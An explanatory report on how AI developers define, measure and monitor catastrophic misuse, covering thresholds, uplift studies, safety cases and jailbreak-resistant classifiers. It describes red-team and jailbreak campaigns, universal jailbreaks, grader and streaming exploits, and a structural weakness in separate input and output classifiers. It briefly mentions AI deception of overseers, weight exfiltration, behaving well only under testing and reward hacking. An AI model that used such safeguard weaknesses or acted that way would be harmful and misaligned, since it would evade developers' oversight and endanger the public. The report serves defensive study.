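# Catastrophic-misuse monitoring and threat intelligence as shared work of trust-and-safety and alignment staff

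## The two groups and the work they share

Companies that develop large AI models monitor how people use them. Much of what they look for, such as spam, fraud and harassment, also occurs on other big online services. A small part is far more serious and includes requests for help with breaking into computer systems, running covert propaganda or developing a biological weapon. The most serious cases are called *catastrophic misuse*, which means deliberately using a model in a way that could contribute to mass casualties or very large damage, mainly through biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

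This work draws on the skills of trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers. *Trust and safety* staff write a service's rules of use, detect and investigate abuse, and enforce the rules. *Alignment researchers* try to make AI systems, including systems more capable than today's, pursue what their developers and users intend. Both groups work on monitoring and on *threat intelligence*, which means finding out who is abusing a system, how and for what purpose, and reporting the findings so that others can act.

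### Trust and safety

In 1999 the online marketplace eBay announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which offered customer support and escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Three years later eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team, whose job was to spot fraud before money changed hands. Payment services also faced fraud. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, early teams dealt with fraud, scams, phishing, spam and malware. Their work expanded in the mid-2000s, when social media filled with material that users posted.

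The social platforms improvised at first. Jackson (2025), in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, interviewed the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who recalled that in 2009 Del Harvey and one colleague handled abuse for all of Twitter. As the platforms grew, they added long rulebooks, reporting lines and contract reviewers. Jeff Allen, who worked at Facebook from 2016 to 2019, told Jackson that after the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, had used Facebook's Pages to reach more than 100 million Americans, the company told every product team to set up its own group to look for such abuse. Allen also said that in those years a few employees would warn about a problem, and management would act on it once it reached the press.

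Routine work now usually starts with a policy team writing a rule. Software and user reports flag possible violations, which go into a queue. Reviewers check each item against the rule, then leave it up, remove it, warn the user or ban the account. Investigators take over when many accounts seem to belong to one operation. For material already identified, platforms rely on matching software, which reduces an image to a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and looks it up in a shared database. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) report in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* that one such database, for terrorist content, held more than 2.3 million hashes in early 2024. They held workshops with 43 experts, and they describe the whole field as a continuing contest between attackers and defenders.

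Companies usually judge this work by the share of viewed content that breaks a rule. In the podcast conversation *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan*, Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer (2025) discuss why that measure can mislead. Iyer, who worked on moderation data at Meta, points out that "nice sweater" may be a taunt and still break no rule. He would rather ask users whether anyone has bullied them.

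Few people train for trust-and-safety work. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 practitioners for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, and 27 mentioned what they had studied. Eight named political science, six social work or psychology, five computer science and four law. The work requires no degree or licence, and Shulruff and Menking doubt that it is yet a profession in the strict sense, although it gained an international standard in 2025.

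### Alignment research

Alignment research began with a worry about highly advanced AI that did not yet exist. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the earliest uses of the term, in the mid-2010s, to writing about such systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives a similar history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could turn out so well or so badly that the research had to be done before it was built. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would lead to human extinction.

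The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these concerns into an agenda that machine-learning researchers could work on. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system on tasks too large or difficult for them to check directly.

A typical project today starts with a way a model might go wrong. Researchers build a test that would reveal the failure, sometimes after deliberately training a model to have it. They measure how often the failure appears with and without a remedy, and publish the result.

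Success in alignment research is hard to show because researchers have to give grounds for believing that a system will *not* do something, even when somebody pushes it to. Most machine-learning papers instead show that a system can do something. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, concludes that a score of 99.9% matters less here than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Published work often falls short of that standard. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, which Navaie coded alone, four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers are too few for a firm rate (the 95% interval for independent checks runs up to about 28%), but they suggest that such checks are uncommon.

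### Misuse and misalignment

Trust-and-safety staff learned their work by dealing with misuse, in which a person directs the harm, while alignment staff learned theirs by studying *misalignment*, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developers and users and no human directs the harm.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who has the bad intent. Its hypothetical example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI system to help with attacks on critical infrastructure. For misalignment, the example is a system that gives confident answers that stand up to scrutiny from human overseers, although the system knows, in a broad sense the paper spells out, that the answers are wrong.

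Misuse and misalignment can overlap. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's computers. Their plans against misuse and misalignment also both include monitoring and limits on access, so the two groups have a technical reason to share tools even if they disagree about priorities.

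The table compares the groups in simplified form.

| | Trust and safety | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| What it studies | How people abuse a service | How AI systems come to act against their developers' and users' intentions |
| Adversary | A person or an organised group | Often the model itself |
| Time horizon | Abuse under way now, and the next product launch | Current models, and more capable ones that may be years away |
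| Measure of success | Fewer violations in view, fewer users harmed | Good grounds for believing that a severe failure will not occur |
| Kind of evidence | User reports, account records, case files | Experiments, evaluations (standard tests of a model), adversarial testing |
| Publishing habits | Confidential for most of its history, more open since about 2018 | Papers, mostly at machine-learning conferences |

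In *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* (2023), Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan explained why the trust and safety field had long kept its methods private. Staff feared for their own safety, companies were unsure how far they could lawfully coordinate, and publishing the details of a case could expose a user. They also didn't want to reveal their methods to adversaries. As a result, practitioners could not easily learn from one another, and much of their knowledge spread through informal conversation.

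Published AI safety research, by contrast, has grown quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted AI safety papers at ten publication venues and found 34 in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, with 97.1% of all such papers at the mainstream venues for machine learning and language technology. The count covers AI safety in general, not only alignment. A researcher who finds a better way to detect dangerous requests will normally want to publish it, but an investigator may think the same paper would help the people they are trying to stop.

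### How practitioners describe the divide

Complaints about the gap go back some years. In August 2024, Callegari's *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety* reported from TrustCon, the professional association's annual conference, that the trust-and-safety and AI communities had developed somewhat independently and needed a common language, and that miscommunication had already led to misunderstandings. In Callegari's examples, a team that assembles training data might not know the established procedures for handling illegal content, and machine-learning engineers might never have written a policy or dealt with a regulator. Not knowing those procedures can have legal consequences, since child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere.

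At the same conference, Dave Willner, then a fellow at Stanford, said that ties between the communities had grown but that significant gaps in safety practice remained. Rumman Chowdhury, who then led Humane Intelligence, said there was much research on AI safety but little practical experience of how people might exploit AI products to cause harm. Their session was about *responsible AI*, which works on the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI systems. It overlaps with alignment research but is a distinct field, so the 2024 reports apply only partly to alignment.

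David Sullivan, who directs the industry body Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, distinguished the groups more carefully in his October 2025 conversation with Frazier and colleagues. He described three sets of people inside an AI company: those who work on the catastrophic risks of frontier models, those who came from responsible AI, and trust-and-safety staff. They have different training and worry about different risks. "I don't think that these teams are talking to each other," he said. He suspected that some AI companies, anxious to avoid the mistakes of social media, expected to get the model right from the start and so saw less need for people who monitor and enforce. He spoke as an informed outsider about the industry in general and offered no evidence from inside a particular company.

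Some of the vocabulary the two groups share causes confusion. Jha and colleagues find three competing meanings of "alignment" in the research literature: that a system reliably does its task, that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, and that it does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. A trust-and-safety specialist may well think of the second meaning when a colleague from alignment research means the third. "Threat model" also has more than one meaning. Jha and colleagues use it for an account of where harm from AI might originate, including harm from a system's own competence. At TrustCon in July 2026, David Orr, who heads the Safeguards team at the AI developer Anthropic, used "threat modeling" to mean sorting out types of bad actor, from sophisticated criminals to "chaos actors", along with well-meaning users who misuse a model by accident. Magid (2026) covered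 the event in *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI*.

Del Harvey, by then chair of the professional association, shared the stage with Orr. By Magid's account, she argued that AI safety is not a new discipline and is better understood as the next evolution of trust and safety. Vykhrest (2025), a former trust-and-safety director, does not go that far in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*. Vykhrest agrees that the two communities work separately on related problems and that AI developers could save years by borrowing from trust and safety, but also grants that frontier models raise new technical problems, including alignment itself and the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its outputs. Vykhrest's position fits the evidence better, because experience with spam and harassment is a poor guide to a model that behaves well only while someone is testing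 it.

The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots*, from August 2025, calls responsible AI and trust and safety "often-siloed" but says that practitioners at the working level are deeply engaged with each other. Both observations can be true if the separation lies mainly in reporting lines and budgets. Alice Hunsberger, who heads trust and safety at the company Musubi, says in All Tech Is Human's *Alice Hunsberger profile interview* that companies often treat trust and safety as a cost centre and keep it short of resources. Most of these accounts come from people who built their careers in trust and safety or nearby fields, so they show the divide largely from that side.

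### Why catastrophic misuse needs both

Everyday abuse gives defenders many examples to learn from. Hash matching worked against child sexual abuse material because, as Kelley and colleagues explain, a fairly limited stock of images, perhaps several hundred thousand, kept circulating. Spam arrives in such volume that a filter can learn from yesterday's messages, and recipients delete or report the ones it misses. Defenders have no comparable record of people asking a model for help with a weapon, because the cases are few, each may look different from the last, and nobody else is in the conversation to report the request.

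Rarity also means that even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles ten million conversations a day and that ten of them are real attempts at catastrophic misuse. A detector that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, will produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. Someone has to find the nine real attempts among them. The detector also misses the tenth, and with a biological weapon one miss may be enough for a catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers can improve both error rates, but the service will still need people with the long-established trust-and-safety skill of working through a large number of doubtful cases.

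The people in those cases react to what the defenders do. Someone who loses an account can open another and reword the request, so a detector that did well last month may do badly now. Both groups know this problem, because investigators follow particular actors as they change their habits and researchers attack their own systems before anyone else does. Neither group can always tell whether a request is dangerous. A question about growing a pathogen may come from a vaccine laboratory, and it takes a biologist to say whether the answer would remove a real obstacle for an attacker.

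Trust and safety, the older field, cannot offer a way to learn without an incident. In Allen's account of Facebook, a public scandal finally led management to act. Learning this way is damaging, but a platform can survive it. Shah and colleagues rule it out for severe harms, because a developer cannot wait for them to happen before deciding how to prevent them and has to prepare while evidence is still limited. Alignment researchers are used to working this way, having spent years designing tests for failures that no one had yet observed.

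Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team that combines specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the usage rules and advises on training. Before a release, it works with government and industry partners to test how much a model adds to what someone could already do in areas such as biological weapons. After the release, automated detectors scan the traffic, and Anthropic describes building them as both a machine-learning research problem and an engineering one. Investigators look for patterns the detectors miss, partly by watching hacker forums and other places where attackers talk.

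Testing and enforcement can inform each other directly. When Anthropic evaluated a tool that lets its model Claude operate a computer, staff found that it could help people produce and spread spam. Before the launch, they built new detection and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Catastrophic misuse is more serious than spam but calls for the same sequence, from a test of what a model can do to a rule about who may use it.

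An organisation chart of this kind shows that the two sorts of expertise are placed close together, but not whether sharing these tasks changes how the groups think about threats, which ones they prioritise and what they decide to do about them. Established trust-and-safety practice may be continuing much as before under a new name.

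## Deciding what counts as catastrophic misuse

A developer has to decide what counts as catastrophic misuse before anyone can monitor for it. "Someone might use this model to build a weapon" is too vague for a reviewer or a piece of software to apply to a particular conversation. Turning that concern into a usable rule takes about six steps. Staff name an actor and a route to harm, find the points on that route where a model could help, and measure how much it helps. They then set a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Last, they write a rule about what users may ask for and list the similar requests that stay allowed. Researchers supply most of the measurement, while trust-and-safety policy writers have long experience writing such rules and exceptions.

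### Setting thresholds

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff begin by identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. They then define the threshold, which the company calls a Critical Capability Level, as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April 2026 and, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, covers three kinds of misuse: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

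OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five tests for choosing areas, which OpenAI was still applying in September 2026. The capability must have a plausible path to harm, and evaluations must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that the same actor could not cause it at the same scale or cost with tools like those of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological weapons, chemical weapons, and cyber attacks pass these tests. Manipulation of opinion, which Google DeepMind includes, is on neither OpenAI's list of tracked capabilities nor its list of those needing more research. OpenAI also keeps a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and warns that the two documents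 may define catastrophic risk differently.

OpenAI calls its lower threshold High and its upper one Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic's thresholds are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

| | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
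| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes production with laboratory equipment and no human |
| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | Significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Substitutes for scarce specialists in a well-resourced team's development of a new weapon |
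| OpenAI, cyber | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Anthropic, cyber misuse | None | None |

A threshold for catastrophic misuse needs a detailed definition. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, the upper biological threshold concerned "moderately resourced" actors whose weapons could do damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic later rewrote the threshold to describe a team with, for example, millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs. The model has to replace a specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world, and the baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. The required severity has also dropped,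 to consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. The new wording is more useful to evaluators, although nobody can test experimentally whether a model replaces a world-leading weapons scientist.

Although Anthropic has no cyber threshold, one goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is for investigations of cyber attacks to need little or no human involvement by January 2027. The missing threshold still means that two leading developers disagree about whether cyber misuse belongs in the same class as a biological weapon. The industry has come to the question late. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in February 2026, was the industry body's first report on applying such frameworks to any single area.

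OpenAI had to use its upper cyber threshold in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It tightened security and paused some internal work on that basis alone. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes further testing. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so staff built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser. OpenAI rated the model Critical, the first to reach that level, and released it two days later with stronger protections, as reported in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI itself judged those protections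 sufficient. It had already said on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework.

### Measuring uplift

Most of the biological thresholds depend on what researchers call *uplift*, the difference between what a person can do with the model and without it. A model's exam score is a poor measure of uplift because the user may ask the wrong questions or ignore good advice. A better measure is a controlled study in which two groups attempt the same tasks and only one may use the model.

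Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran such a study with 57 biology novices, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). "Dual-use" knowledge can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and "in silico" means on a computer. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one long coding task each, randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Participants working with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers, while those working without it could use the web with AI search summaries turned off. The questions came from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, and the longest tasks allowed up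 to 13 hours.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of practical virology problems, the novices' average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277, against 0.222 for experts working without AI. On a test about human pathogens, it rose from 0.104 to 0.413, against the experts' 0.310. Experts still scored higher in molecular biology, by 0.325 to 0.253. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, so the claim that novices overtook them should be treated with some caution.

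In many of the tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In molecular biology, the models alone scored 0.492, nearly twice the assisted novices' score. People who learn to use the models better could therefore gain more than these participants did. The models also date from the first half of 2025, and later ones are stronger.

One set of tasks, a long virology design exercise, showed no uplift. The control group scored 0.582 and the group with AI scored 0.534, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search, where a model would have helped most. The result is hard to interpret because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

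The study tested only work done on a computer. Someone who can pick the right explanation for a failed experiment may still be unable to fix the experiment. Laboratory work takes manual skill, materials that a supplier may refuse to sell, and the patience to fail for months, and the study measured none of these. Zhang and colleagues call the step to the physical laboratory an urgent open question. The 17% is therefore not a novice's chance of producing a pathogen, and a developer cannot assume that the risk of an attack rises by a factor of 4.16. The written-question results also come from only ten people, regardless of how many questions each answered.

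The finding that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards is weaker evidence than it sounds for the harsh conclusion Zhang and colleagues draw from it. Participants may have had difficulty without reporting it, and a legitimate scientist might have asked many of the same questions. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter protections than its earlier models.

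### Putting a price on safeguards

An uplift study can show that a model is dangerous without safeguards. To argue that the model is safe enough to release with them, some developers write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Shah and colleagues distinguish two forms. An inability case argues that the model could not help much even if someone tried to misuse it. Anthropic's February assessment of new biological weapons was an inability case, and it rated the risk low "but with substantial uncertainty". Once a model has the dangerous capability, the developer needs a control case, which argues that the safeguards are effective.

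*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) sketches a quantitative control case. Testers attack the safeguards and estimate how much time and effort it takes to bypass them. The developer then estimates how much that extra effort would deter or delay attackers, and uses the result to calculate expected harm. The case succeeds if the safeguarded model does not raise the risk above a limit.

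A much simplified example with invented numbers shows how the conversion works. Suppose 100 people a year set out to make a weapon that would kill 10,000 people. Ninety give up after three months and ten after a year. Without the model, the ninety have no chance of succeeding, and each of the ten has a 1 in 10,000 chance. On average, that is 10 × 1/10,000 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year. With an unprotected model, three months' work gives a 1 in 10,000 chance, and each further month adds another 1 in 10,000, up to 10 in 10,000 after a year. With safeguards, attackers spend some of their months getting past them before the model helps.

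| | Deaths a year from the ninety | Deaths a year from the ten | Total | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Unprotected model | 90 | 100 | 190 | 180 |
| Safeguards cost two months | 0 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Safeguards cost seven months | 0 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

If the developer's limit is 20 added deaths a year, safeguards that delay attackers by two months are not enough, and a seven-month delay just meets the limit. The two-month safeguards stop every impatient attacker but only slightly hinder persistent ones. Quickly closing accounts and fixing weaknesses may therefore matter more than the initial barrier, because both make a persistent attacker start again.

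The arithmetic assumes that every attacker must work out how to get past the safeguards separately. Once somebody publishes a *universal jailbreak*, an input that gets past the safeguards on most prohibited questions, doing so takes almost no effort for anybody, and the added deaths go back towards 180. A safety case of this kind therefore has to include a promise to notice and respond in time. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, which they call an arbitrary stand-in for whatever a developer can conservatively expect to manage.

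The inputs are even less reliable. Nobody knows how many people attempt such a weapon or how long they persist, and doubling the number of attempts doubles every figure in the table. The chances of success would have to come from studies like Zhang and colleagues', which don't test laboratory work. Paid testers may also be quicker or less determined than a real attacker. An attacker who gives up on one company's model may turn to another's, in which case the safeguards have moved the harm without preventing it. Anthropic makes a related point that developers with the weakest protections would set the pace for the whole industry.

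So the total is not very reliable. A developer can more reliably compare how much risk two safeguards remove, because the unknown number of attackers cancels out. Laying out the case this way also shows which guess to improve first.

### Writing the rule

Reviewers need rules for judging individual requests, because a threshold only describes a model's capabilities. For example, a rule might prohibit helping anyone to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily. The policy writer would have to decide which pathogens count, whether summarising a published paper is help, and whether it matters that the user is writing a novel. The writer would also have to identify related topics that are allowed, such as how vaccines work, why infections spread in hospitals and what happened in past state weapons programmes. Allowed and prohibited requests are more alike in cyber security, where a defender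 may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. The wording is even more important because engineers can train a classifier, a model that scores conversations for prohibited content, directly from the written rules.

Measurement can help policy writers decide where to draw the line. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues most often rated explanations of concepts as the most useful help they got, and only 12% chose the detection of errors. But the answers they produced suggest that help with errors mattered more. With AI, the share that corrected a major error rose by an estimated 37 percentage points, while independent explanation hardly changed. The interval is wide (6 to 67 points) and an AI model did the coding, but the result still matters for policy, because a rule that forbids step-by-step instructions and permits troubleshooting might leave the more valuable help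 untouched. A policy writer would be unlikely to guess this from reading conversations, and a researcher who knew it would still need someone to define "troubleshooting".

Anthropic's published policy formally separates assessing catastrophic risks from setting rules for users. Internal subject-matter experts assess the risks, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the result. The rules for users are in a separate Usage Policy, which Anthropic mentions as a way of dealing with *other* concerns. But in the same document, Anthropic relies on "quickly detecting and acting on Usage Policy violations" as a protection against biological weapons, so the document's argument for safety depends partly on rules it does not contain.

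The two groups tend to set the threshold differently. Trust-and-safety staff want a rule that two reviewers will apply in the same way and that a user can understand after losing an account, which favours acting on clear violations and leaving doubtful items alone. Researchers who set a threshold by possible harm can't wait for a violation. OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it could not rule out a dangerous capability, without waiting for anyone to misuse the model. If that standard were applied to individual requests, a vaccine researcher would lose access because of what somebody else might do with the same answer. Under the reviewers' standard, though, an attacker could keep access while asking twenty questions that each look like coursework.

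Zhang and colleagues also observe that a refusal is easy to recognise and may send a determined user elsewhere, and that a plausible but wrong answer often works better because it wastes the user's time. Neither trust-and-safety nor alignment staff are likely to welcome this approach. A legitimate scientist flagged by mistake would receive false laboratory advice with no sign that it was wrong, and alignment researchers would have to build deception into models they are trying to make honest.

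Developers have mostly dealt with the conflict by making the rule depend on who is asking. Anthropic exempts users it has vetted from some of its classifiers. OpenAI had Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considered higher-risk, and at first limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned ordinary users that the checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

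## Building classifiers that resist jailbreaks

A developer with a written rule still has to apply it to millions of conversations a day, far more than reviewers can read. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests helps, but not enough. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own training stopped only 14% of about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Developers therefore add classifiers that can block a request or cut off an answer.

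Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the research paper behind Anthropic's post, explain how to build such classifiers from a written rule.

### From a written list to a trained classifier

Building a classifier starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and prohibited content. The published example, on chemical weapons, prohibits help with acquiring or producing the most strictly controlled chemicals, turning them into weapons, and getting around suppliers' checks. The list of permitted content is much longer and ranges from cooking and cleaning products to metallurgy and wastewater treatment. It also includes fake IDs and phishing scams, which are harmful but which a chemical-weapons classifier should leave to other safeguards.

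Sharma and colleagues found the list of permitted content, a device that trust-and-safety policy writers already use, essential for keeping mistaken refusals down.

The next step is to turn the list into training examples. Real cases of catastrophic misuse are too rare to train on, so Anthropic had a language model write examples. This model had not been trained to refuse. It wrote requests in every category, then both harmful and harmless answers. Another model filtered out any refusals. Software then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless requests. When the threat changes, staff can edit a category and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

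Anthropic used these examples to train two classifiers, both language models adapted to this task. The input classifier scores the user's prompt, and the output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. At each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold.

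Users can start reading a response at once, but some harmful text might reach them before the output classifier stops it. Sharma and colleagues checked what a user would have seen in 10,000 attacks. In 117 of them (1.17%), the classifier stopped the response too late.

### What the 2025 tests found

To test a prototype, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack it, a practice known as red-teaming. It ran the programme with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 actively took part. They received a description of the system's design and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that got answers to all ten questions. An automatic grader compared each answer with what an unprotected model would give, and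 accepted it if it had at least half the detail. For most of the programme, participants could try again after learning which of their answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six when Sharma and colleagues required half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. When they required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. They estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's summary uses the cautious end of that range, "over 3,000 hours".

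The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it much too strict for real use. Testing also exposed problems outside the classifiers. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grader, so their answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the output.

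Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant. That figure also applies only to chemical weapons. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when it used the prototype's broader list.

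In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a classifier-guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The conditions favoured the attackers because a grader gave them immediate feedback and the classifiers stayed the same all week. In normal operation, Anthropic could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated the system. Even so, the classifiers only delayed determined attackers, so the speed of the response matters as much here as in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues.

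Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much a partly successful defence reduces the risk. Suppose building a weapon takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and an attacker with an unprotected model has a 95% chance of completing each one. With classifiers in place, the attacker gets a full answer for 60% of the steps and a half-detailed answer, which gives a 50% chance of success, for the other 40%. The average chance per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77. The chance of completing all 50 steps therefore drops from about 8% (0.95^50) to about two in a million (0.77^50).

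The drop looks large because the model treats each step as a separate chance to fail. An attacker with a universal jailbreak gets a full answer at every step, which brings the figure back to 8%. An attacker may also notice a bad answer and ask again. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and it mainly helps explain why Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks than about occasional leaks.

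### Scoring the whole exchange

Further testing showed that separate input and output classifiers had a structural weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) explains that an answer can look harmless on its own but be dangerous when read with the question. The output classifier had no access to the question, and the input classifier had to judge the question before there was an answer, when the purpose of the request might not yet be clear.

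Attackers who exploited this weakness got worse answers from the model. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it fell to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worried about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that somebody could find a method that reduces the quality of answers even less.

They replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier*. It scores the prompt, then scores the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time in the context of the whole conversation so far. The existing input classifier already did this well, so no special training was needed. The new setup took 50% more compute to run than the old pair because a larger model now scored the outputs.

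Anthropic compared the systems by counting *high-risk vulnerabilities*, attacks that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in about 226,000 on the exchange classifier. At the old rate, they would have found about four in that many attempts, so the result is encouraging, but the difference could easily be luck.

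### A cheap screen before the stronger classifier

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running an expensive classifier on everything wastes money. In a *cascade*, a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The expected cost per exchange is

C = c1 + f × c2

where c1 is the cost of the cheap screen, c2 the cost of the stronger classifier and f the share of exchanges that the screen passes on.

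In Anthropic's first cascade, the screen used about one third as much compute as the stronger classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If c2 is 1, then C = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, so the cascade uses less than half the compute needed to run the stronger classifier on everything. The screen accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. They report a total saving of 5.4 times over the original exchange classifier, including a threefold saving from a newer model and better engineering. Combining that threefold saving with the formula's result gives nearly 7 times, so the formula probably leaves out some compute, or the rounded inputs hide it.

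If the screen in a cascade flags a harmless chemistry question, the stronger classifier normally clears it and the user notices nothing. Staff can therefore give the screen a low threshold for flagging, and they need to, because the stronger classifier never receives an attack that the screen misses. For example, if the screen flags 95% of real attacks and the stronger classifier catches 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 90%.

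Since the screen was now the main source of extra computation, Anthropic replaced it with a *probe*. As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for every token. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

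Training a probe to work during an answer is harder than it sounds. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe must produce a score at every token. Two exchanges may open with the same innocent paragraph, and only one may later turn dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, because half the exchanges that begin with it have a harmful label. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token t by

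w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

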